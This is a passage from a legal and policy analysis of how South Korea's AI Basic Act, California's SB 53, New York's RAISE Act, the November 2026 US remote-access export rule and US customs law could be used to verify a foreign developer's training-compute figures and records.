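Article 40 gives officials the power to inspect a company when they suspect a breach or receive a complaint. They may demand material from the company and enter its offices to examine its books and documents. The minister can then issue a corrective or suspension order, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Korean companies disliked this article more than almost any other. In April 2025 the government said it might soften the power by decree, and Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease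 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported a fear that one investigation could cripple a startup.

The right of entry is of little use against the Brazilian developer, whose only Korean address is its representative's. The right to demand material is more useful, since it could in principle extend to scheduler entries and bills. But refusing would cost a developer little, because fines only go up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, ties them to three breaches: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order. Withholding documents is not one of them, so the ministry would apparently have to issue an order first and then fine the company for ignoring it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* calls this enforcement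 approach moderate compared with the EU's, but that seems to understate the gap, since the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million.

The ministry has deferred investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. A doubtful compute figure would probably not qualify. The Act may also change before the deferral ends. In March the ministry set up a study group of about 40 experts, which was due to propose reforms in the second half of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *과기정통부, AI 기본법 손본다…제도개선 연구반 출범* (2026).

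### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot get below the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. The definition does not mention where the training took place.

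Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Brazilian developer falls under the Act only because these later steps are counted along with its pretraining.

The Act does not specify which computation counts as part of reinforcement learning. During that stage the model produces many answers, and only part of the computation adjusts the weights. Suppose that nine-tenths of the developer's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for this stage went into producing answers. If the developer left those operations out, its total would be 9.84 × 10^25 FLOP and the Act would not apply. The Act's plain wording seems to include them.

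Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They have to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and update it every year. They also have to report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). These reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports of serious safety incidents. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but it does not have to publish the training compute.

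SB 53 therefore does not require a developer to keep a compute log or publish the total. Its one retention rule requires a developer that redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, to keep the full version for five years. The rule does not cover a compute figure that the developer never included in the document.

A careful developer would keep the log anyway, because total training compute determines whether the Act applies. If the state's attorney general disputes a developer's claim that its model is below the threshold of 10^26 operations, the log is the developer's best defence. A cynical developer might instead keep few records, because the attorney general would have to prove in court that the model had passed the threshold, and thin records would make that harder. American courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence once it has reason to expect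 a lawsuit, but the logs may be gone long before then if the cluster routinely deletes them every 90 days.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and, like other heads of state departments, can subpoena documents in an investigation. SB 53 adds no right to enter a data centre or test a model, but it protects employees who report violations. An engineer who has seen the real totals could be the state's most useful source, though the protection probably would not help one employed in São Paulo.

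The legislature did not regard the definition as final. It acknowledged in the Act's opening findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that this could call for further legislation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought some of the main definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature also replaced a compute-based test for deciding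 which developers count as large with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), and revenue is much easier for an official to check.

The RAISE Act is more explicit than SB 53 about its reach. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". The Brazilian developer trained its model in São Paulo, but if its chatbot answers a subscriber in Buffalo, the model is presumably deployed in New York and probably operates there in part. The developer does not need an office in the state to be covered.

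New York also requires large developers to register, in effect. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement with its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. The company renews the statement every two years and pays a share of the running costs of DFS's new AI office. New York will therefore have a list, with addresses, of the developers that consider themselves covered. SB 53 does not give California such a list. However, the article's description of the statement does not include a compute figure, and a developer that believes it is below the threshold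 will not file one.

The retention rules became weaker during the negotiations. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep their safety protocol and test results for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards, and to show the protocol to the attorney general on request. Someone checking the test results might well have asked about the training, although the results are not a compute log. The amendment largely replaced these rules with California's, in which the five-year period applies to redacted information. It is safer to assume that the attorney general would now have to rely on the general power to subpoena a business suspected of breaking the law. An earlier amendment had removed a requirement to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

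The new office within DFS will administer the Act and enforce some of its provisions, while the attorney general enforces others, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. DFS can also write regulations, and this power may matter more for compute records than anything now in the Act. MultiState quotes the Act as allowing DFS to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". DFS could use this to ask every registered developer for its total training compute and how it calculated that figure, as the EU does. It is less clear whether DFS could also make developers keep scheduler entries, because the quoted wording mentions only reporting and publication.

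### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The federal government may yet override both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws it considers too burdensome. The White House argues that 50 different sets of rules would stifle innovation. The complaint has some basis, since California and New York alone require two sets of documents and set two deadlines for reporting incidents. However, the New York amendment removed many of the differences between the two laws.

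In July the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which a state AI law would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC, which had already argued that the president has no authority to preempt state law, replied that the agency has none either. None of these measures is a statute, and at the end of November it was still unclear whether any court would rule on them before Congress legislated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

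In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have checked compliance with safety plans, but they could also have asked to see a compute log. Neither state law gives anyone comparable access.

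The same two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which cover much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A separate state law on keeping compute records might still be allowed, unless a court treated it as a form of risk transparency.

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Such a federal minimum would let California and New York keep any stricter provisions in their laws, though someone would have to decide which provisions count as stricter.

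### One model in three markets

Suppose it is spring 2027, the RAISE Act is in force, and the Korean ministry has started to investigate and fine companies. The Brazilian developer says its model took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and it has filed nothing in any of the three places. A former engineer tells the authorities that the total was 1.2 × 10^26. The discrepancy is small, and could come from assuming 33% utilisation when the chips averaged 40%. It is within the EU's 30% margin, but the two American laws do not specify a margin.

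| Authority | What it could demand | From whom | After a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | The Article 32 safety results; material relevant to a suspected breach, which could include the compute log | The developer, whose representative submits the safety results | A corrective or suspension order, then a fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying it |
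| California's attorney general | The documents required by SB 53; compute records by subpoena | The developer; firms in California that hold relevant records | A court order to comply with the subpoena; a suit for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |
| New York's DFS | The disclosure statement, incident reports, and anything it adds by regulation | The developer | Enforcement of the provisions assigned to it |
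| New York's attorney general | Compute records by subpoena | The developer; firms in New York that hold relevant records | A court order to comply with the subpoena; a suit for up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones |

In all three places, the main duties apply only above 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose model stayed below that threshold would have owed no safety results, framework or disclosure statement, so an authority has to establish the model's total training compute before it can penalise the developer for the missing documents. The authorities would have to start by using their investigative powers, based on the engineer's account. In Korea, the ministry can start investigating on suspicion of a breach, but it would also have to show that the model is among the most advanced and could seriously affect people's rights.

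The American subpoenas are harder to enforce abroad. A court in California or New York could probably claim jurisdiction over a company that sells subscriptions to people in the state, but getting documents from São Paulo might require the help of a Brazilian court, assuming that no local law forbade the disclosure. Courts also rarely collect penalties for foreign governments. The states can still reach the developer's money and contracts in the United States, and a company with many paying customers there would probably rather comply than lose them. South Korea's threat is more direct because its minister can order a suspension, although the fine for ignoring the order is trivial for a company with $900 million in revenue.

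The two attorneys general have one advantage over the European Commission, because they can subpoena third parties as well as the developer. If the Brazilian developer had rented its chips from an American cloud company, either attorney general could try to obtain the bills from that company without the developer's cooperation. A bill for about 84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips would fit the engineer's account of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but it would also fit the developer's figure at 33%, so the attorney general would still need measured utilisation. If the developer had trained on its own chips in Brazil, there would be no American bill to subpoena.

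## The US remote-access rule of November 2026: records kept by chip suppliers and data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips in Brazil still had to buy them, and most advanced AI chips are American designs. US export law applies to these chips even abroad. A chip made in another country with American technology can also fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it remains subject to them after a foreign firm builds it into a server. The United States can therefore demand records from the companies that sell the chips and the data centres that run them, even where it has little power over the developer.

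The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended this approach to cloud computing on 19 November 2026. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the computing power that foreign data centres may supply to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule already applies, while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term.

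### Two proposals from 2024

BIS had earlier tried to get information about training more directly. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, verify the identity of foreign customers and report any whose purchase could lead to a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. In September 2024 it proposed that American companies report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones. This proposal also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips.

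Both proposals were based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before BIS had made either final. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting proposal, but BIS could still finish the cloud proposal because it was also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The government would have learned little from either proposal about a model that a foreign company trained in a foreign data centre, because they covered reporting by American companies and identity checks by American cloud services.

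A third attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the export of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinds it and deletes the control on weights, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The deleted control was the only one tied to a model's training compute, and US export controls on AI now mainly cover chips and the capacity they provide.

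### The licence trigger

The new § 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.

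Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of roughly 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of its GB200 system exceed the trigger. The rescinded Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice the trigger amount in a year without a licence.

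The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to restricted companies from the rest.

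The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies if the data centre's customer is training models for a restricted company or providing models to one. Suppose the Brazilian developer rents 5,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and supplies its model to a bank in Shanghai. The developer is not a restricted company, but a firm selling more chips to the Johor data centre may need a licence because of the bank.

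Section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It would apply to a Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Johor, but not to one renting them in Texas. The cloud proposal of January 2024 would have covered the Texas rental.

### Capacity and training compute

The trigger limits how many chips a restricted company can use at one time, while the thresholds in the AI laws count operations over the whole training run. A customer can therefore exceed one limit while staying below the other. The figures below assume H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

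| H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Length of run | Training compute | Above the licence trigger? | Above the EU's 10^25 FLOP? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 757 | 11.98 million | 1 year | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |
| 757 | 11.98 million | 450 days | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 317 million | 1 day | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 317 million | 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |

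In a little over a year, a Chinese company could train a model that the EU presumes to have systemic risk while staying under the trigger. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take it more than ten years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The trigger therefore makes the largest runs impractical on a single site, as BIS wants, but an official in Brussels or Seoul can learn very little from it about any particular model.

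Switching an H100 to 8-bit numbers widens the gap, because it roughly doubles the chip's speed but leaves its TPP, which is speed multiplied by bit length, unchanged. At the same utilisation, the company with 757 chips could reach about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year by the EU's count.

The trigger is easier to check than a training threshold, however. An inspector can look at the contract and count whether a customer has access to 758 chips. Chips count towards the total whether they are used to train a model, used to answer users' questions or left idle, so nobody has to examine the customer's program.

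The one exception is for computing that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software an online shop uses to rank its products. The data centre needs no licence for this, provided that someone files a report with BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and may not generate new content. Cloud providers do not normally see their customers' code, as Heim and colleagues found, so a data centre relying on this exception may have to take the customer's word or start monitoring the work.

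### Customer checks and the records behind them

Most of the rule's new records come from a note to § 744.24 on what an exporter must find out. A company selling chips or servers "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's checks on its own customers. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone from a restricted country. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

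This is a way to get records from a foreign company without BIS sending a demand that a Malaysian court might decline to enforce. The server company in California asks the data centre in Johor for the customer checks, and risks breaking the law if it ships without them. A data centre that wants next year's chips has a strong commercial reason to answer.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that one will be needed if the recipient later provides more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. BIS treats such a change of use as a new "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips do not move. The data centre's owner or operator then needs the licence, including an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

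The data centre has to track how many chips each restricted customer can use, so that it knows when it is near the trigger. Most data centres already have this in their billing records. The ownership checks are harder, particularly where the customer resells the capacity. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to identify their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

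A file assembled this way could show that a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company had access to 2,000 H100s from March to September. It would identify the customer, its owner and perhaps the hours of use, which is better evidence of who used the chips than any of the AI laws require. But it need not contain the number of training tokens, measured utilisation or even the name of a model, so it would provide almost no evidence of what the customer trained.

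Data centres that were already supplying restricted companies when the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS decides on licences case by case and can attach conditions, so it could also require an applicant to keep scheduler entries for the restricted customer and send in monthly totals. The transition terms are poorly drafted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the "significant" amount of computing that brings an existing data centre under it, although the 12-million trigger is the likely meaning. The rule also does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

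### Five countries and the monthly reports

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS believes chips sent to these countries are especially likely to end up with prohibited users. Every new shipment of these chips to the data centre of the Brazilian developer from the previous section would now need an American licence. A 120-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 H100s, so BIS would have a fair idea of what the developer could train before training began.

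Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. They list the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date.

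These reports supply two of the four numbers in the hardware formula, the number of chips and each chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers (its TPP divided by 16). BIS can therefore calculate the most that a shipment could compute in a given time. But if an American cloud company in Johor rented the chips to fifty customers, the supplier's report would not show how long each customer ran a job or how efficiently the job used the chips.

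BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences that could include import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. Import restrictions would be the rule's only measure at the American border. They would put pressure on governments to police their data centres, but would not involve checking the training records of imports, and they might miss models delivered online.

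### Five years of records, and who may see them

The EAR already had a general chapter on records, Part 762, which the new rule amends. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 762.6 Period of retention* requires companies to keep EAR records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, the end of the transaction, and any known re-export, transfer within a country or diversion. Since BIS counts a prohibited change of use as a transfer, a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer in the fourth year may restart the period for the chips' records. If an agency has asked for a record, the company needs the agency's permission to destroy it, even after the five years.

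The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recordkeeping* (2021) sets out the inspection power in § 762.7. A company in the United States can be subpoenaed if it does not cooperate voluntarily, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A foreign company that has to keep records under the EAR must produce them for inspection and copying when an American official asks, including an official from an embassy. On paper, this power is broader than the European Commission's power over general-purpose models, because it covers data centres and suppliers as well as developers.

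The duty covers only records that the EAR requires, which mainly concern transactions in controlled items, such as contracts, correspondence, invoices and customer checks. It probably does not cover a scheduler log showing how one tenant split its chips between two training runs, unless a licence condition or a specific request requires that log. By contrast, the EU's ten-year file must contain the total training compute, but not the commercial records behind it.

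American officials generally need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS has officers at some embassies who visit foreign buyers to confirm that controlled goods are where they should be. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy for governments that block these visits. After 60 days without a check, it would start putting the companies concerned on a list that restricts their purchases, and after another 60 days it could move them to the Entity List, its main export blacklist. During a visit, an officer can count servers and compare serial numbers with invoices, but cannot see what the chips were computing earlier.

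Penalties are much heavier than under the Korean law. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum above $300,000, whichever is higher, and deliberate violations can be crimes. If 758 H100s cost $25,000 each, the maximum civil penalty for selling them without a required licence would be about $38 million. Losing access to new chips could cost a foreign data centre far more.

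### Whether the statute covers remote access

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. For years it said that renting out computing power was not such an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider runs the user's job and returns the result, without sending the user any commodity, software or technology.

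BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the statute to cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes this history as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation, and considers the agency's authority for parts of the rule unclear.

The best defence of the rule is that it regulates hardware. Export law has long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and requiring a licence for a chip that will serve a Chinese military laboratory is an ordinary control on end use. This argument works well for a new shipment to Johor but is weaker for chips that have been there for two years. The operator has not moved or sold those chips. It has only signed a contract with another customer, and calling that a "transfer" looks a lot like regulating the service.

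BIS also claims that many of these rentals were already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. BIS now says that this requirement always covered chips in a third country if such a company used more than half of the data centre's computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about past deployments contestable. Those claims also fit poorly with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which said that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies might require a licence if the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Data centres could reasonably have concluded from that statement that ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

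The US government had already broadened what it counted as an export in June 2026, when an order treated access to Anthropic's models as one. Under BIS's older opinions, a foreigner's use of software on an American server did not count as an export as long as no code or controlled technology left the server. If access to a finished model is an export, the company offering it may have to keep export records for an online service. Those records would identify the users but would not cover the model's training.

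A legal challenge would be difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rules on court review of agencies. A data centre might have to wait until BIS penalised it and then contest the penalty. Even if it won, some record-keeping duties would probably survive, because hardly anyone disputes that BIS can require a licence, customer checks and five years of paperwork when an American company ships chips abroad. A court would be most likely to strike down the duties on operators that merely change customers.

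### Auditing the supply to each customer

Under a proposal from September 2026, auditors would check twice a year how much computing power each provider supplies to each customer. The records would then reflect training compute more closely than the licence trigger does, because auditors would add up use over time.

For example, a customer might rent 700 H100s from each of four unrelated providers. Each provider supplies about 11.1 million TPP, just under the trigger, so if the sites are not linked, that amount alone does not require anyone to get a licence. Over six months at 40% utilisation, each set of chips performs about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The four together perform 1.7 × 10^25, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. If the customer connected the sites for a single training run, the sites might count as linked data centres, but the providers might not know.

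Separate audits of the four providers would miss this. Someone would have to combine the results for each customer, which requires providers to identify customers in the same way and trace subsidiaries to their parent companies. Like a cloud bill, the combined total would only set an upper limit on the compute used for any one model. But it would contradict a developer that reported an impossible figure, such as a single run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on those chips in that period, or claimed to have had no access to large clusters.

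### Checking the chips themselves

Customs officers can check chips more easily than training logs, because chips are physical goods. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to inspect semiconductor shipments. They first looked for chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, which the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop ordering. The checks then widened to other advanced chips, including ones smuggled in despite US export controls. China's aims were partly the opposite of Washington's, but the inspections show that customs officers can look for particular AI chips when a government makes it a priority.

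The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some chip sales to China possible in January. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but the bureau would need the buyer's records in China to learn whether the buyer screens its customers properly.

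Malaysia plans to check data centres after the chips have arrived. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required permits to send high-performance American AI chips onward, so it should have some record of chips leaving as well as arriving.

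Import figures and electricity readings are more useful together. If a data centre has imported 20,000 H100s, which draw about 14 megawatts at their rated power, but its meter never goes above 5 megawatts, many of the chips are switched off, idle or somewhere else. An inspector then has a good reason to visit and count them. The Malaysian authorities would hold this evidence, and the European Commission or an American attorney general would have to ask them for it.

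## US customs law: import records, online delivery and searches of drives

In the United States, inspecting the training records of a finished AI model would fall to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which already has wide powers to examine importers' records and search travellers' devices. No customs law makes a compute log one of the records CBP can demand for a foreign model. CBP could demand one for imported goods if another law made the log a condition of entry, but a model delivered online would still bypass customs.

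Suppose the Brazilian developer of the 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model also makes delivery robots, which run a smaller model trained using the large one. A distributor in Miami imports 200 robots at $20,000 each. One of the developer's engineers flies in from São Paulo with the large model on a drive. American customers use the large model online as a chatbot.

### Who has to keep import records

Section 1508 of the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title sets out the general duty to keep import records. It applies to the owner, importer and consignee of the goods, whoever files the import papers, their agents, and anyone who knowingly causes the import. They must keep most records for five years from the date of entry, the longest period the statute lets CBP require. The EU's authorised representative must keep its file for ten years.

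The Miami distributor clearly has this duty. The developer may have it too, since it knowingly sends its robots to the United States. A shop that buys robots from the distributor usually does not, unless it controls the terms of the import or supplies designs or parts. Under the customs rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, a consumer who buys an imported car from a dealer does not have to keep records, but a transit authority that wrote detailed specifications for foreign-built subway cars must keep them.

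The regulations define records broadly enough to include, in principle, the compute log of a training run in São Paulo. The definition includes "technical data", meaning data about a business or engineering operation, even one outside the United States.

But the duty covers only records that a business normally keeps and that relate to the import or to the information in the import papers. The papers for the robots give their description, quantity, value, tariff classification and country of origin, none of which normally depends on training compute. The distributor also has no compute log among its normal records, because the developer never sent it one, and section 1508 does not require it to get one.

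Customs might occasionally see part of the log when valuing imported goods. When there is no usable sale price, for instance because a foreign parent company ships goods to its own subsidiary, customs can calculate a value from the producer's costs. An auditor might then ask for the cloud bill for training the robots' model, which could list chip types and hours. But the auditor would be checking the duty owed on the robots, and no customs rule depends on how many operations the training took.

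### Entry records and other records

Section 1509 of the same title of the U.S. Code gives CBP the power to examine records, with stricter rules for "entry records" than for others. An entry record is one that a law or regulation requires for the entry of the goods, even if no officer asked for it at the port. The importer must produce it within 30 days of a demand, or sooner if CBP needs it to decide whether to admit the goods.

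An importer that wilfully fails to keep or produce an entry record faces a penalty of up to $100,000 or 75% of the goods' appraised value, whichever is less. For negligence, the limit is the lesser of $10,000 and 40% of the value. These limits apply to each release of goods. If the 200 robots arrived in one shipment worth $4 million, the distributor would risk at most $100,000 for a wilful failure, or 2.5% of the shipment's value.

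CBP publishes a list of entry records in an appendix to the regulations. The list does not include compute logs, but it does include several records of what happened to goods before they reached the United States.

| Entry record | Goods | Can an officer check it against the goods? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mill certificate, including chemical composition | Steel | Yes, by testing a sample |
| Statement under the Toxic Substances Control Act | Chemicals | Partly, because a laboratory can identify the substance |
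| Kimberley Process certificate, meant to keep out diamonds that finance rebel wars | Rough diamonds | Hardly, because a stone's origin is difficult to establish |
| Certificate of origin and declarations about forced labour | Goods suspected of involving forced labour | Rarely, because the goods look the same either way |

The forced-labour documents are the best comparison because conditions in a foreign factory, like training compute, leave little or no trace in the finished product, so the evidence has to come from the producer. US law already makes some imports depend on such evidence, and a compute record would not be out of place on the list. The list has an open category for "Other Federal Agency Records", so CBP could add the record without creating a new type of import document.

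CBP has no penalty of its own for records that are not on the list, but it can examine them and issue a summons. It can summon the importer, anyone who holds records of the import, or any other person it "may deem proper", which is broad enough to include an American cloud company. However, the summons must serve a customs purpose, such as checking an entry or enforcing a law that CBP administers, and must set an appearance in the United States within 100 miles of where CBP served it. CBP would find it hard to serve a data centre in São Paulo that has no American officer or agent.

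If someone ignores a summons, CBP can ask a federal court to order compliance. Anyone who then disobeys the court is in contempt, and CBP may bar that person's imports and withhold goods that have already arrived. After a year, it can treat the withheld goods as abandoned and sell them. A company that regularly imports cars or robots would probably fear these measures much more than a $100,000 penalty.

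### Online delivery

Customers who use the chatbot receive no goods through a port. The leading American case on whether incoming data count as an import is the Federal Circuit's *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. ITC* (2015), which concerned clear plastic aligners that straighten teeth. A company in the United States scanned patients' teeth and sent the scans to its affiliate in Pakistan, which worked out the tooth positions for each stage of treatment and sent back digital models. The American company 3D-printed the models and moulded the aligners around them.

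A competitor, Align Technology, complained to the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which can block imports that infringe patents. The Commission decided that the digital models were "articles" under the Tariff Act of 1930 and ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing them. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent and trade cases, reversed the decision two to one because it read "articles" to mean "material things".

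The majority relied on dictionaries from the period and on how the Act works. The Act lets officials seize articles and turn them away at ports, which they can't do to an electronic transmission. Its original tariff schedules ran to 95 pages and listed only physical things. Judge Newman dissented, arguing that Congress had written the Act to support industries based on new technology and that it should cover today's forms of commerce. Under the majority's reading, a file is an article if it arrives on a disc but not if it arrives over a cable. Judge Newman's reading would avoid this odd result, but the majority accepted it and left any change to Congress.

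The case was about the Commission's power to block imports, not CBP's record duty, which applies to "merchandise". But the court also described merchandise as limited to tangible items, so the record duty probably does not cover downloads either. The court used the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies on unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, but this should not weaken the decision much, because the judges thought the law was clear and did not defer to the Commission.

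The U.S. Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, had itself reached a similar position in 1981, when it held that it had no legitimate interest in taxing or counting data that crossed the border electronically. It later applied this view to a man who wanted to receive the *Mongol Messenger* newspaper from Ulaanbaatar as a computer file and print it in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. By then, the tariff schedule stated that telecommunications transmissions "are not goods subject to the provisions of the tariff schedule". The agency's 1998 ruling *Internet; Importation; General Note 16(b), HTSUS; Software modules and products* dealt with the same exemption for software sent over the internet.

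The exemption has moved from one general note of the tariff schedule to another over the years. In a 1997 edition published by the USITC, the next item exempts records and other data about a business or engineering operation, whether on paper, tape or other media. A drive holding only the developer's compute logs might therefore fall outside the schedule too, even if someone carried it through the airport.

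US export law is broader than customs law on this point, and no general rule requires the two to match. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models treated online access to a model as an export, so an American chatbot's answer to a customer in Brazil can involve an export from the United States. But a Brazilian chatbot's answer to a customer in Miami is not an import of merchandise.

### The lapsed moratorium on digital duties

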